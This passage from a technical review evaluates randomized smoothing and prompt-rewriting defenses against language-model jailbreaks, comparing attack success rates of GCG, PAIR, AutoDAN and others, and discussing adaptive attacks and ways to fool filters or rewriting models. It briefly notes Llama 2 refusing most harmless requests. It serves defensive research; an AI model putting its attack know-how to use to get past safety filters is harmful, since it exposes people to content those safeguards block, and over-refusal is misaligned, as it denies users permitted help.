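The printed condition does not explain the reported radius of 14.6 either. The tests used 100,000 copies of each prompt at 99.9 percent confidence. Even if every copy led to a refusal, the condition would hold for at most seven altered tokens with 70 percent of tokens visible. Within a radius of 14.6, an attacker could also rewrite nearly all of an average AdvBench request, including the harmful part.

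The measured attack success rates don't depend on the theorem. With 70 percent of tokens visible, GCG succeeded on 1.2 percent of requests, down from 84.2 percent on the undefended model. This drop makes the method a promising empirical defense, although the paper's figures for ordinary use are inconsistent. At the same setting, one table gives an accuracy of 94.1 percent on the general-knowledge test MMLU and another gives 67.9 percent.

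### Hybrid smoothing for text and images

Some content is harmful only in combination, such as a hateful meme made from an innocent caption and an innocent photograph. Separate certificates for the text and the image therefore do not certify the pair. Delattre and colleagues replace random tokens in the text, add Gaussian noise to the image and compute one bound for both.

The knapsack picture still applies. Each item is now a noisy text paired with a noisy image, and its price is the price of the text multiplied by that of the image. Because Gaussian noise varies continuously, ties between prices disappear and a single cutoff determines which pairs the worst filter flags. For masked text, the bound has a compact form. If the attacker alters d tokens and moves the image a distance ε, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the guaranteed share is

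β^d · Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ), where q = (p − 1 + β^d) / β^d,

provided that q is positive. Φ is the bell-curve function from the image certificate.

With p = 0.95 and β = 0.25, altering one token leaves a guaranteed share of 0.20. Moving the image by one standard deviation of the noise leaves 0.74. An attacker who does both can bring the share down to 0.11.

To test this, Delattre and colleagues collected 400 memes that LLaVA-Guard labeled unsafe although it accepted the text and the image separately. They added noise only to the appended part of the text, and the original caption stayed legible. The certified average was 3.07 tokens for text and image together and 3.26 for text alone. Both averages come from 100 examples that they selected because at least one method could certify them, so the averages over all 400 would be lower. If the attacker could alter tokens anywhere in the text, the averages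 were 0.33 for text and image together and 1.02 for text alone.

The threshold was again 0.000046, which Chen and colleagues had calibrated for other filters and for prompts without images. With 10,000 copies per example and β = 0.25, the masking bound cannot certify more than five appended tokens, even if the filter flags every copy. The bound for random replacement is nearly the same. In the experiments, almost no certificates remained at five tokens.

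The same paper compares hybrid smoothing with MMCert, an earlier method that gives the filter a random subset of the words and image patches. MMCert certified none of 100 examples because, according to the paper, no example's share of flagged copies exceeded the threshold. But with half of the input visible, the filter flagged 12 percent of copies on average, so some examples must have exceeded 0.000046. The comparison evidently used a much stricter threshold for MMCert than for hybrid smoothing.

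## What happened when attackers knew about the defense?

Certificates that allow for changes anywhere in a prompt cover only about two tokens. Beyond that, the evidence for smoothing comes from attacks that failed, and most of those were transfer attacks, found against undefended models. SmoothLLM is public and simple, so an attacker who learns that a chatbot uses it can apply it to an open model and keep searching until a prompt gets through. Robey and colleagues call adaptive attacks of this kind the "gold standard" for evaluating robustness.

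The best attack on a system usually takes its defense into account. Even when such an attack fails, it gives only an upper bound on robustness. The failure is weaker evidence of robustness if the search for an attack was poor, and random defenses tend to make searches worse.

### Why random defenses are hard to test

GCG relies on gradients. SmoothLLM draws random characters, counts yes-or-no judgments and picks one response, and none of these steps has a useful gradient. Robey and colleagues prove that SmoothLLM is non-differentiable and conclude that GCG cannot attack it adaptively.

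That conclusion is more about GCG than about SmoothLLM. An undefended chatbot poses the same problem, because a judge's verdict on its answer is also yes or no. GCG gets around this by maximizing the probability that the answer opens affirmatively. An attacker can also avoid gradients entirely by trying many candidate prompts and keeping those that score best.

Randomness makes the scores unreliable too. Suppose one candidate prompt succeeds on a random copy half the time, and a slightly better one succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the attacker tests each on ten copies and sees only whether the model complied, the better candidate scores higher in just 59 percent of comparisons. The attacker can use more copies, but each one requires another answer from the model. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), for example, SmoothLLM uses six copies, so scoring one candidate takes six answers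 instead of one. GCG by default makes about 256,000 queries to find a suffix, and ten copies per query would raise that to 2.56 million. An evaluator with a modest budget may stop long before a determined attacker would.

Image researchers had already learned to distrust such failures. Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses that seem robust only because the attacker's gradients are missing or misleading.

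In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether randomness itself makes a defense more robust. For each of three random image defenses, they built a fixed version that reuses the same random draws for every input, then attacked both versions. The fixed and random versions of randomized smoothing were equally robust once each used about five noisy copies of an image. Another defense adds noise to an image and then cleans it with an image-generating model. It classified 88 percent of attacked images correctly with fresh noise, 67 percent with one fixed noise pattern and 83 percent when it alternated between two. With three patterns it matched the random version. Most of the protection therefore came from averaging or cleaning, which an evaluator can test without randomness.

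An evaluator could freeze SmoothLLM's random choices, so that every candidate prompt faces the same alterations, and see whether the search then succeeds. This test would be useful even if nobody deployed the fixed version. With a single fixed draw, the search might succeed only by exploiting that draw, but using several draws would reduce this problem. Fresh randomness can also help an attacker, because a resubmitted prompt gets another chance.

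### The SmoothLLM team's own attack

Robey and colleagues tried to attack their own defense adaptively. They first considered averaging GCG's objective over many perturbed copies of a prompt, as attackers had done for images. This failed because changing a character can alter how the text splits into tokens, so the copies had different numbers of tokens and their gradients could not be added together.

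They therefore built a differentiable surrogate for SmoothLLM that changes whole tokens instead of characters. Every copy then has the same number of tokens, so they could average the gradients. They ran GCG on the surrogate to find suffixes that worked well across its random copies, then tested those suffixes against SmoothLLM with ten copies per prompt. The suffixes did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. On this basis, the paper's abstract describes SmoothLLM as resistant to adaptive GCG attacks, and Robey repeats the finding in his thesis.

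The surrogate's noise is much milder than SmoothLLM's, assuming both used the same percentage q. In a typical 96-character suffix of 20 tokens, each token covers nearly five characters. At q = 10 percent, SmoothLLM changes about nine characters in the suffix, which damages seven or eight of the 20 tokens on average, while the surrogate changes only two tokens. A search for suffixes that survive two changed tokens would not necessarily produce one that survives seven.

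The surrogate also leaves the harmful request intact, while SmoothLLM garbles it along with the suffix. The final step is still a transfer attack, though from a better source than an undefended model.

Robey and colleagues report how the suffixes did against SmoothLLM, but not against the surrogate. If the suffixes also failed against the surrogate, GCG was too weak to solve even the easier problem. If they succeeded, the surrogate was probably too unlike SmoothLLM for the attack to transfer. Their test can't separate these explanations from the one they favor, that SmoothLLM is hard to beat. It does show that one natural extension of GCG isn't enough to beat it.

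They also wrote that future research should look for "robust attacks" that low-compute randomized defenses cannot stop. Within a year, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reported one in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*. They tuned a different kind of attack to withstand random perturbations. It succeeded on 86 to 90 percent of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 with SmoothLLM in place, and on 96 percent without it.

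The test setup is unlikely to explain these figures. SmoothLLM was altering 20 percent of the characters, the highest level in its original tests on Llama 2. A safety classifier judged the answers, so few of the successes are likely to be confused replies to garbled text. The rates appear to count a request as broken if any of three runs worked, but a real attacker could also try three times. The attack needed the model's output probabilities and chat format, which an attacker has for an open model but may not have for a commercial one.

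### A stronger search against eight systems

Chen and colleagues tested several defenses with I²-GCG, a strengthened version of GCG. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and the defense (a white-box attack) and had the search score each candidate suffix on the complete defended system.

In preliminary tests, weaker searches made a defense look stronger than it was. I²-GCG, which searches without gradients, succeeded on 88 percent of requests against Llama 3 with a perplexity filter when its search took the filter into account, and on 8 percent when it ignored the filter, with the same number of steps. Adding gradients to the search lowered the rate from 88 to 42.7 percent, so at least in this setting, a defense that deprives the attacker of gradients hinders the attack very little. The 42.7 percent is an average over three runs that differed only in their random seed, with success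 rates of 42, 82 and 4 percent, so the last run alone could have made the filter look like a strong defense.

The main test used 50 AdvBench requests and 20-token suffixes. It covered the undefended models and seven defenses. Four of the defenses were deterministic: the perplexity filter and three that add text to the prompt to steer the model toward refusing. The table gives robustness, the percentage of requests that the model still refused under attack.

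| Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four deterministic defenses | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| SmoothLLM | 62 | 68 | 64 |
| Random token replacement | 82 | 86 | 82 |
| Random token masking | 86 | 88 | 80 |

The four deterministic defenses looked strong in transfer tests, where Chen and colleagues ran I²-GCG against undefended models and then tried the resulting suffixes on defended ones. The defended models refused between 70 and 100 percent of requests. When the search included the defense, the refusal rate on Llama 3 fell from at least 98 percent to zero for all four defenses.

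The random defenses held up far better, though SmoothLLM let through 32 to 38 percent of the attacks, whereas Robey and colleagues had reported less than 1 percent for GCG. The two tests differed in search algorithm as well as in what the attacker knew, so the gap can't be attributed to adaptation alone. The judge again checked replies against a list of refusal phrases, so it may have counted some confused replies as successful attacks. The two token-based defenses also used a second model to repair each noisy prompt, so their lead over SmoothLLM is weak evidence about which kind of noise is better.

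### Why the high figures are doubtful

Chen and colleagues do not believe the random defenses are as robust as measured. They argue that 20 added tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain why the request is dangerous. A safety filter should then label the whole prompt safe, so its true robustness against 20 added tokens ought to be low. Since the robustness measured with the attack is still more than 60 percent, they conclude that randomness is preventing the search from finding attacks that exist.

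This argument applies better to a safety filter than to the chatbots in the table. The defender loses nothing if a chatbot obeys an added instruction to refuse, so the example doesn't show that 20 tokens can make a smoothed chatbot give a harmful answer.

Other evidence supports their suspicion, however. With random masking, Vicuna refused 86 percent of the attack's requests whether or not the search included the defense. Full knowledge of a defense should give an attacker at least some advantage, so the lack of one suggests that the search could not use that knowledge. Zheng and colleagues' result also supports the suspicion, since SmoothLLM on Llama 2 stopped 68 percent of the I²-GCG attacks but at most 14 percent of theirs. Their attack was not limited to a 20-token suffix, so the 14 percent figure doesn't refute the 68 percent figure within Chen and colleagues' threat model, but a chatbot's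 operator cannot hold attackers to that limit.

The certificates offer little reassurance because they cover only a few changed tokens and apply to filters rather than chatbots. A smoothed chatbot's true robustness to a 20-token suffix could be anywhere between near zero and the figures in the table.

### How hard should an evaluator try?

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations required a defense to withstand an attacker who knows how it works, adapts to it and has a large computing budget. They did not consider a defense secure just because breaking it took a day on a cluster of graphics processors. They used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search over text, and an online competition with more than 500 human participants. They checked all successful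 attacks by hand because automated judges can be fooled.

The team broke 12 published defenses, most of them with attack success rates above 90 percent. The original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the 12. One defense trained a model to ignore prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against it 2 percent of the time, but adaptive search raised the rate to 96 percent. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed on every request.

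None of the 12 was a smoothing or erasing defense. Three rely on added prompts, three on training, four on filters, and two on a check whose details the attacker is assumed not to know. The most similar is MELON, a defense against prompt injection that runs the model twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same actions. The adaptive search beat it 76 percent of the time without information about how it worked and 95 percent of the time with that information. An attacker can get past MELON by making the model behave differently in the two runs. An attacker facing SmoothLLM has the opposite task of making the model misbehave in most of the runs, so the success against MELON doesn't predict how SmoothLLM would do.

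The standard is still useful for judging how SmoothLLM has been tested. Robey and colleagues used one gradient-based method on a stand-in for the defended system, but *The Attacker Moves Second* describes gradient attacks on language models as unreliable and recommends working with text directly. Chen and colleagues attacked the defended system itself without using gradients, but searched only for short suffixes. Zheng and colleagues got the highest success rates with a different kind of attack. All three teams relied on automated searches. On a selected set of defenses and scenarios in *The Attacker Moves Second*, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time.

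*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), which proposes a competing method, also ran PAIR directly against several defended models, without designing a new attack for each defense. PAIR uses only the model's answers, so it doesn't need gradients. Across four test settings, it succeeded against SmoothLLM 8, 28, 40 and 60 percent of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* criticizes evaluations that apply general-purpose attacks without modification, so by its standard these rates are better read as a minimum.

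### Adapting to erase-and-check

Pratap and colleagues observe that a defense with a guarantee also has a precise precondition that others can check. An attacker who understands the proof behind erase-and-check won't waste effort on suffixes that it covers. It makes more sense to choose an attack outside the threat model and then get it past the filter.

*The Attacker Moves Second* suggests that fooling the filter can be feasible. Its adaptive search succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three filters and 71 percent of the time against a fourth. Three of the four filters were versions of BERT trained to recognize attacks, much like the DistilBERT filter that Kumar and colleagues trained for erase-and-check. But these filters look for injected instructions rather than harmful requests, and the search had access to their confidence scores. With erase-and-check, the attacker must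 also fool the filter on every shortened version of the prompt, which should make the task harder even where the proof doesn't apply.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* reports PAIR tests in which erase-and-check, with attack success rates between 2 and 12 percent, did better than SmoothLLM in all four settings. PAIR rewords the request, so the certificate doesn't explain these results. Either the filter must have caught most of the reworded requests or the chatbot must have refused them. The paper also reports that erase-and-check made the system significantly less helpful, and a defense that rejects many harmless prompts will also stop many attacks.

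## Do these defenses stop attacks written in plain language?

These defenses stop some plain-language attacks. On the open model Vicuna, SmoothLLM blocked 95 percent of the working GCG suffixes in one benchmark, but only a fifth of the working prompts from PAIR, an attack that rewords requests in fluent English. Erase-and-check blocked more of the fluent attacks, but its proof doesn't cover them, so its results depend on how good its safety filter is. Several groups have since tried rewriting prompts instead of garbling them. This stops more of the fluent attacks and does less damage to ordinary questions, but it lacks the kind of certificate that made smoothing attractive.

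### Why fluent attacks survive typos and deletions

A few typos can break a GCG suffix because it depends on an exact sequence of tokens, but a plain-language attack depends on what its sentences mean. It might present the harmful request as part of a story or a job, and that framing remains when some words are misspelled. When SmoothLLM changes 5 percent of characters (q = 5 percent), a five-letter word has a 77 percent chance of staying intact. At 10 percent the chance is 59 percent, and four in five of the changed words have only one wrong letter, which language models can read without much trouble.

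SmoothLLM works only if the noise disrupts the attack but leaves the request readable. In a fluent attack, the framing is as readable as the request, so noise heavy enough to obscure the framing will usually obscure the request too.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* compares character-level and word-level noise, using ten copies and changing 10 percent of the text. The figures are attack success rates in percent, and the ranges cover three kinds of change at each level.

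| Attack | No defense | Characters changed | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 95 | 3 to 10 | 17 to 26 |
| PAIR | 98 | 72 to 78 | 50 to 60 |

Changing words works better against PAIR, probably because losing a word can remove part of the framing. Even so, at least half of the attacks still succeeded. The paper's main comparison puts SmoothLLM at 52 percent against PAIR on Vicuna, well below the 72 to 78 percent here, so the settings probably differed.

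Erase-and-check's guarantee usually doesn't cover fluent attacks, because they reword the request or surround it with more text than the erase length allows, so no deletion leaves the plain request. The filter may still catch some of these prompts, but only testing can show how often.

### SmoothLLM against PAIR

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, uses one language model to attack another. The attacking model rewords a harmful request, the target model answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacking model then uses the score to write another version. *JailbreakBench* reports an average of 34 queries for PAIR on Vicuna, compared with 256,000 for GCG.

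Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against PAIR with ten copies and q = 5 percent. The results are from 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82 | 81 | 47 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 43 | 25 |

On average, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate by 60 percent. The paper's text reports a 29-fold reduction on GPT-3.5, but the figures in its table work out to about sixfold.

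Even sixfold is probably an overestimate. A perplexity filter should let fluent prompts through, as it did on Vicuna, yet the filter alone cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 76 to 15 percent. *JailbreakBench* also reports large drops on GPT-3.5. PAIR succeeded 71 percent of the time with no defense, 17 percent with a perplexity filter and 18 percent after deleting words that aren't in a dictionary, though neither defense should have much effect on fluent English.

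The most likely explanation is that most of these prompts no longer worked on GPT-3.5 when the researchers replayed them. OpenAI could have changed the model in the meantime, and the benchmark's own team suspects that safety patches caused a similar drop for GCG. If so, SmoothLLM's own effect on GPT-3.5 was closer to a drop from 15 to 12 percent than from 76 to 12. However, in the tests by Robey and colleagues, deleting non-dictionary words left the rate at 76 percent, which doesn't fit this explanation. It also left the rates on the other three models exactly unchanged, perhaps because the prompts contained no such words and the team carried over the old figures. The result on Vicuna is more reliable because anyone can download a copy of that model that doesn't change.

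### JailbreakBench's comparison of defenses

*JailbreakBench* tested SmoothLLM and erase-and-check on 100 harmful requests, using the same attack prompts for both. SmoothLLM used ten copies and swapped 10 percent of the characters, and erase-and-check used an erase length of 20. Both used Llama Guard to detect harm. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters separately judged the final answers. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human experts on 90.7 percent of 300 examples, compared with 56 percent for a list of refusal phrases.

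Besides GCG and PAIR, the benchmark includes two attacks that rely on handwritten text. AIM is a fixed role-play template from a website that collected jailbreaks. The random-search attack combines a handwritten template with a suffix that a program tunes by trial and error. Each cell below gives three attack success rates in percent: with no defense, with SmoothLLM and with erase-and-check.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
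|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80 / 4 / 17 | 3 / 0 / 1 | 47 / 0 / 3 | 4 / 4 / 2 |
| PAIR | 69 / 55 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 71 / 5 / 2 | 34 / 19 / 1 |
| AIM | 90 / 73 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Random search | 89 / 68 / 24 | 90 / 0 / 25 | 93 / 4 / 8 | 78 / 56 / 10 |

SmoothLLM did little against AIM on Vicuna, which fits the idea that typos don't disrupt a role-play. Robey and colleagues had reported success rates near zero for random search against SmoothLLM, but here the attack still worked on 68 percent of requests to Vicuna and 56 percent to GPT-4. On Llama 2, its success rate fell from 90 percent to zero. Vicuna and Llama 2 may differ because the handwritten template alone works on Vicuna, while the attack on Llama 2 also needs the fragile suffix.

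The zero success rates for PAIR and AIM on Llama 2 don't show whether the defenses work, since both attacks failed even without a defense. They failed because the model was very cautious. It also refused more than 60 percent of a matching set of harmless requests.

Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, repeated part of this test by replaying the benchmark's 82 PAIR prompts for Vicuna. SmoothLLM cut the success rate from 84.1 to 65.8 percent, or from 69 successful prompts to 54. The benchmark's drop was nearly the same, from 69 to 55, but its rates are lower because it divides by all 100 requests.

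On Vicuna, erase-and-check stopped every PAIR prompt, which its guarantee doesn't cover, but let through 17 percent of the GCG prompts, whose 20-token suffixes the guarantee does cover. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which is only that erase-and-check will catch as many attacked requests as its filter catches plain ones. The filter, Llama Guard, presumably missed at least the requests behind those GCG prompts even without a suffix. It is harder to explain why it caught every PAIR prompt. In two other papers, GCG never succeeded on Vicuna and PAIR succeeded 6 to 10 percent of the time, as one would expect, but those papers used different filters or request sets.

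All of these are transfer attacks, which the benchmark's team calls possibly the simplest type of evaluation. The rates are therefore only a lower limit on how often an attacker who adapts could succeed.

### How much do the deletions help?

Tests by Ji and colleagues, though run for another purpose, make it possible to separate the effect of the deletions from that of the filter. In one baseline, the chatbot's own model classifies a prompt as harmful or harmless. In their version of erase-and-check, the same model classifies shortened versions of the prompt, made by deleting tokens from the end. On Vicuna, the filter alone let through 30 percent of PAIR prompts and 30 percent of prompts from AutoDAN, which refines handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. With deletions, it let through 10 percent of PAIR prompts and 2 percent of AutoDAN prompts.

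The extra checks in erase-and-check helped against attacks outside the threat model, perhaps just because they gave the filter about 20 more chances to flag a prompt. They also gave it more chances to reject harmless prompts. In a test of following precise instructions, Vicuna satisfied 46.8 percent of the prompts with no defense, 28.7 percent with the plain filter and 22.9 percent with erase-and-check.

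The protection against AutoDAN weakened when the attacker could adapt to the defense. When Ji and colleagues ran AutoDAN directly against the defended system instead of replaying old prompts, its success rate against erase-and-check rose from 2 to 60 percent on Vicuna and from zero to 24 percent on Llama 2.

### Changing the prompt without losing its meaning

Adding enough typos to stop fluent attacks would harm ordinary users before it stopped the attacks. Hase and colleagues found that swapping 10 percent of characters lowered Vicuna's score on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, from 61.5 to 27.8 percent. At that noise level, two thirds of the PAIR prompts still worked.

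Replacing a few words with synonyms may work better. *JailbreakBench* includes a defense that gives each word a 5 percent chance of being replaced with a synonym, then sends the model a single altered copy, with no vote. No attack succeeded on more than 24 percent of requests against this defense. AIM's success rate on Vicuna fell from 90 to 17 percent. However, GCG's rate on GPT-4 rose from 4 to 15 percent, so a small rewording can also make a failed attack succeed.

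RESTA, a method from Hase and colleagues, adds noise to the prompt's embeddings, the long lists of numbers that a language model uses in place of tokens. It makes ten noisy versions of the embeddings, runs the model on all of them, and chooses each of the first 20 tokens of the answer by majority vote. The model then generates the rest of the answer from the unaltered prompt. Voting on only the first tokens works because a model that begins by refusing usually goes on refusing. Voting on tokens also removes the need for a judge.

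At a low noise level, RESTA cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 84.1 to 50 percent and barely lowered the AlpacaEval score, from 61.5 to 60.5. RESTA's trade-off between blocking attacks and preserving response quality is clearly better than SmoothLLM's, but 30.4 percent of PAIR attacks still succeeded at a higher noise level, which lowered the AlpacaEval score to 50.3.

### SemanticSmooth

SemanticSmooth, the method of Ji and colleagues, keeps SmoothLLM's vote but uses the chatbot's own language model to rewrite each copy. There are seven kinds of rewriting. Three change single words by correcting spelling, putting verbs into the past tense or replacing words with synonyms. Another three rework whole sentences by paraphrasing the prompt, summarizing it or translating it into French. The last converts the prompt into Markdown, a simple text-formatting system. The model samples its wording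 at random, so the same instruction gives different copies.

The system makes ten rewritten copies of the prompt and, like SmoothLLM, returns one of the answers that agree with the majority. An ordinary user therefore gets an answer to a rewritten question that still makes sense.

No single kind of rewriting suits every prompt. Spelling correction barely changes a film-review request, but it doesn't change a well-written jailbreak either. A summary may drop a jailbreak's cover story, but also details that an honest user needed. Ji and colleagues therefore train a small network, called a policy, to pick the rewriting for each copy. It reads the prompt and assigns a probability to each of the seven kinds of rewriting. Training rewards the policy when the language model refuses a jailbreak and when it answers a harmless prompt correctly.

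The trained policy mostly chose summaries and formatting for jailbreaks, and spelling or tense changes for harmless prompts. The table shows results on Vicuna for prompts replayed from the undefended model, using 50 harmful requests. The first three columns are attack success rates (lower is better) and the last two are scores on ordinary tasks (higher is better), all in percentages.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Instruction following | AlpacaEval |
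|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 46.8 | 86.9 |
| SmoothLLM (swaps) | 0 | 46 | 56 | 18.7 | 58.7 |
| Erase-and-check | 0 | 10 | 2 | 22.9 | 62.8 |
| Paraphrases only | 12 | 40 | 52 | 40.7 | 76.0 |
| Summaries only | 4 | 28 | 28 | 29.1 | 63.1 |
| SemanticSmooth with policy | 2 | 20 | 26 | 44.2 | 84.4 |

When the policy chose among the seven rewritings, SemanticSmooth let through fewer than half as many PAIR prompts as SmoothLLM, and Vicuna did nearly as well on ordinary tasks as it did without a defense. Performance dropped more on Llama 2, whose instruction-following score fell from 44.7 to 31.1 percent. Choosing rewritings at random worked much worse than the policy and let through 44 percent of PAIR prompts on Vicuna.

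Most of the gain therefore comes from the policy, which has in effect learned to recognize jailbreaks. It trained on 50 prompts each from GCG, PAIR and the instruction-following test. The test prompts were different, but training on PAIR's style still gives the policy an advantage against PAIR. AutoDAN and AlpacaEval are fairer tests because neither was in the training data, and the policy did well on both. An attack that the policy misclassifies as harmless would mostly get light corrections, and with spelling correction alone, 52 percent of PAIR prompts worked on Vicuna.

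Ji and colleagues also ran PAIR and AutoDAN directly against the defended models. With SemanticSmooth in place, PAIR succeeded on 34 percent of requests to Vicuna, 2 percent to Llama 2 and 20 percent to GPT-3.5. AutoDAN succeeded on 42 percent to Vicuna and 18 percent to Llama 2. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for replayed prompts, because the undefended rates also differ. PAIR succeeded on 100 percent of requests to undefended Vicuna in the replay test and 76 percent in the direct test. SemanticSmooth removed 80 percent of PAIR's successes on Vicuna when the prompts were replayed and 55 percent when PAIR could respond to the defense.

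### DR-Smoothing

DR-Smoothing, from *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (May 2026), combines the two approaches. It first disrupts each copy with random changes to characters or words, then repairs the copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewritings. The disruption is meant to break the attack, and the repair makes the text readable for the model. In one example, the original prompt is a request for a letter written in lowercase. After the disruption damages several words, the model's answer uses capitals. The repair turns the prompt into a request for a message "using only lowercase letters", and the model complies.

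If most of the copies draw a refusal, or exactly half, the system returns one of the refusals. Otherwise it answers the original prompt.

#### What the guarantee assumes

Let α be the probability that the model refuses one treated copy of a given jailbreak. The paper's theorem states that a vote over N copies ends in a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

A 95 percent guarantee with ten copies requires α to be at least 0.887. With two copies, which the paper suggests as a faster setting, the theorem can't guarantee more than 63 percent, even if the model refuses every copy.

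The theorem follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of random outcomes strays from its expected value. The paper calls the theorem tight, but it is only correct. Exact calculation shows that α = 0.70 is already enough for 95 percent with ten copies.

The larger problem is that the theorem takes α as given, and α is what a defender needs to know. The theorem shows that if the model usually refuses single copies of an attack, it will almost always refuse after a vote, but it doesn't identify any attack that meets this condition. When PAIR still succeeds more than 70 percent of the time despite character noise and a vote, α must be below one half for many of its prompts, and the theorem doesn't guarantee protection against those prompts.

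To connect α with the amount of noise q, the paper adds the assumption that

α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq,

and calls L a Lipschitz constant. Such a constant normally sets a ceiling on how fast a quantity can change. Here it serves as a floor, so the formula assumes that refusals rise by at least a fixed amount with each bit of added noise. If L were 5 and the model never refused the intact attack, disrupting 17.7 percent of the text would be enough for the 95 percent guarantee. But the paper reports no measured value of L, and the value would depend on the attack. This has the same weakness as SmoothLLM's k-unstable assumption: it presumes that the attack is fragile, which is doubtful for fluent prompts.

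The paper also argues that repair strengthens the guarantee because it changes the prompt further, so less disruption is needed. That holds only if the repair moves the text away from the attack, since a repair that restores the damaged words would undo the disruption.

#### Results

The tests compare DR-Smoothing and SemanticSmooth, each using a trained policy. The attacks include AutoDAN-Turbo, a later method that collects and combines jailbreaking strategies. For replayed prompts, each cell gives the attack success rate in percent with no defense, with SemanticSmooth and with DR-Smoothing. The column for PAIR run directly against the defense gives only the two defended rates.

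| Model | PAIR, replayed | PAIR, run directly | AutoDAN-Turbo, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98 / 22 / 20 | 28 / 22 | 80 / 44 / 38 |
| Llama 2 | 12 / 4 / 2 | 4 / 2 | 31 / 6 / 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 / 14 / 10 | 16 / 12 | 60 / 46 / 38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56 / 24 / 12 | 22 / 16 | 64 / 38 / 31 |

DR-Smoothing did better in every comparison, but often not by much. All the PAIR rates are even numbers, which suggests 50 requests per test, so a two-point gap may come from a single request. Most of the protection seems to come from rewriting, which both methods use. AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded against DR-Smoothing on 38 percent of requests to Vicuna and Qwen2.5, even though the test used replayed prompts.

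PAIR gained only zero to four points when it could respond to DR-Smoothing. This is encouraging, but PAIR is a general attack with no special way to exploit the repair step. The paper does not describe an adaptive run of AutoDAN-Turbo, the attack that did best against its defense.

The system also keeps most of its accuracy on ordinary tasks. With the policy, instruction-following accuracy fell only from 38.1 to 36.7 percent on Vicuna and from 63.2 to 61.2 percent on GPT-3.5. It is less clear how the system produced these scores. By the stated rule, it answers harmless prompts in their original wording, so it should lose accuracy only when it refuses one by mistake. Yet with rewritings picked at random, Vicuna's accuracy fell to 30.5 percent. Either the system refused about a fifth of the harmless instructions it would have handled correctly, or the team scored answers to rewritten prompts.

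### Where rewriting runs out

A faithful paraphrase keeps the writer's meaning, which in a plain-language attack includes the framing. Ji and colleagues suggest that a summary can remove a fictional cover story, but in their own example, the summary of a PAIR prompt still casts the model as a character in a story and tells it how to begin its answer.

Framing can survive paraphrasing even when the attack is gibberish. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 prompts with GCG suffixes, and in 83 of them it turned the suffix into a readable instruction, such as to write in a certain tone or format. To test whether the model had invented these instructions, the team showed people an answer to one of the original prompts along with two paraphrases. People picked the matching paraphrase 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, which suggests that at least some of the paraphrases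 preserved how the model had interpreted the suffix.

Tests that ran PAIR directly against each kind of rewriting showed the same pattern. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 76 percent of the time with no defense, 72 percent against translation and 64 percent against paraphrasing, both of which aim to keep the prompt's full content. Summarizing, which discards some of the text, worked best and lowered the rate to 38 percent. It was also among the worst rewritings for ordinary tasks, so SemanticSmooth needs a policy to decide which prompts to summarize.

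Attackers could also target the rewriting model, because it reads their text. In SemanticSmooth, it is the same model that the defense is supposed to protect. An attacker could look for a prompt that misleads both the rewriting and the answer. Hase and colleagues raise this concern about defenses that use an extra language model, and they list avoiding one among RESTA's advantages. PAIR might find such a prompt by chance when run against the whole system, but neither paper on rewriting describes an attack aimed at the rewriting step.

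There is also no obvious way to certify a defense of this kind. A certified radius needs a distance, such as the number of changed tokens, and researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between two meanings. SAFER avoided this problem by assuming that the attacker can only swap words for synonyms from a fixed table, but a jailbreaker can write any sentence.

A defender could in principle measure how much the random rewritings of two prompts overlap. If the two distributions of rewritings shared 90 percent of their probability, the refusal rates for the two prompts could differ by at most 10 percentage points. But long texts have so many possible paraphrases that samples from the two prompts would hardly ever include the same one, which makes the overlap very hard to estimate. The defender would also need to know which plain request a disguised prompt stands for. A program that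 could reliably work that out could pass the plain request to the safety filter, making the smoothing mostly unnecessary.

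## What do the extra passes cost?

Defenses that rewrite a prompt, garble it or delete parts of it run a model many times for each question a user asks. The operator needs more computation for these runs, and users face delays, wrongly refused requests and worse answers. These effects don't always increase together. For example, running more copies of a prompt takes more computation but can improve the answers.

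### Ten answers to one question

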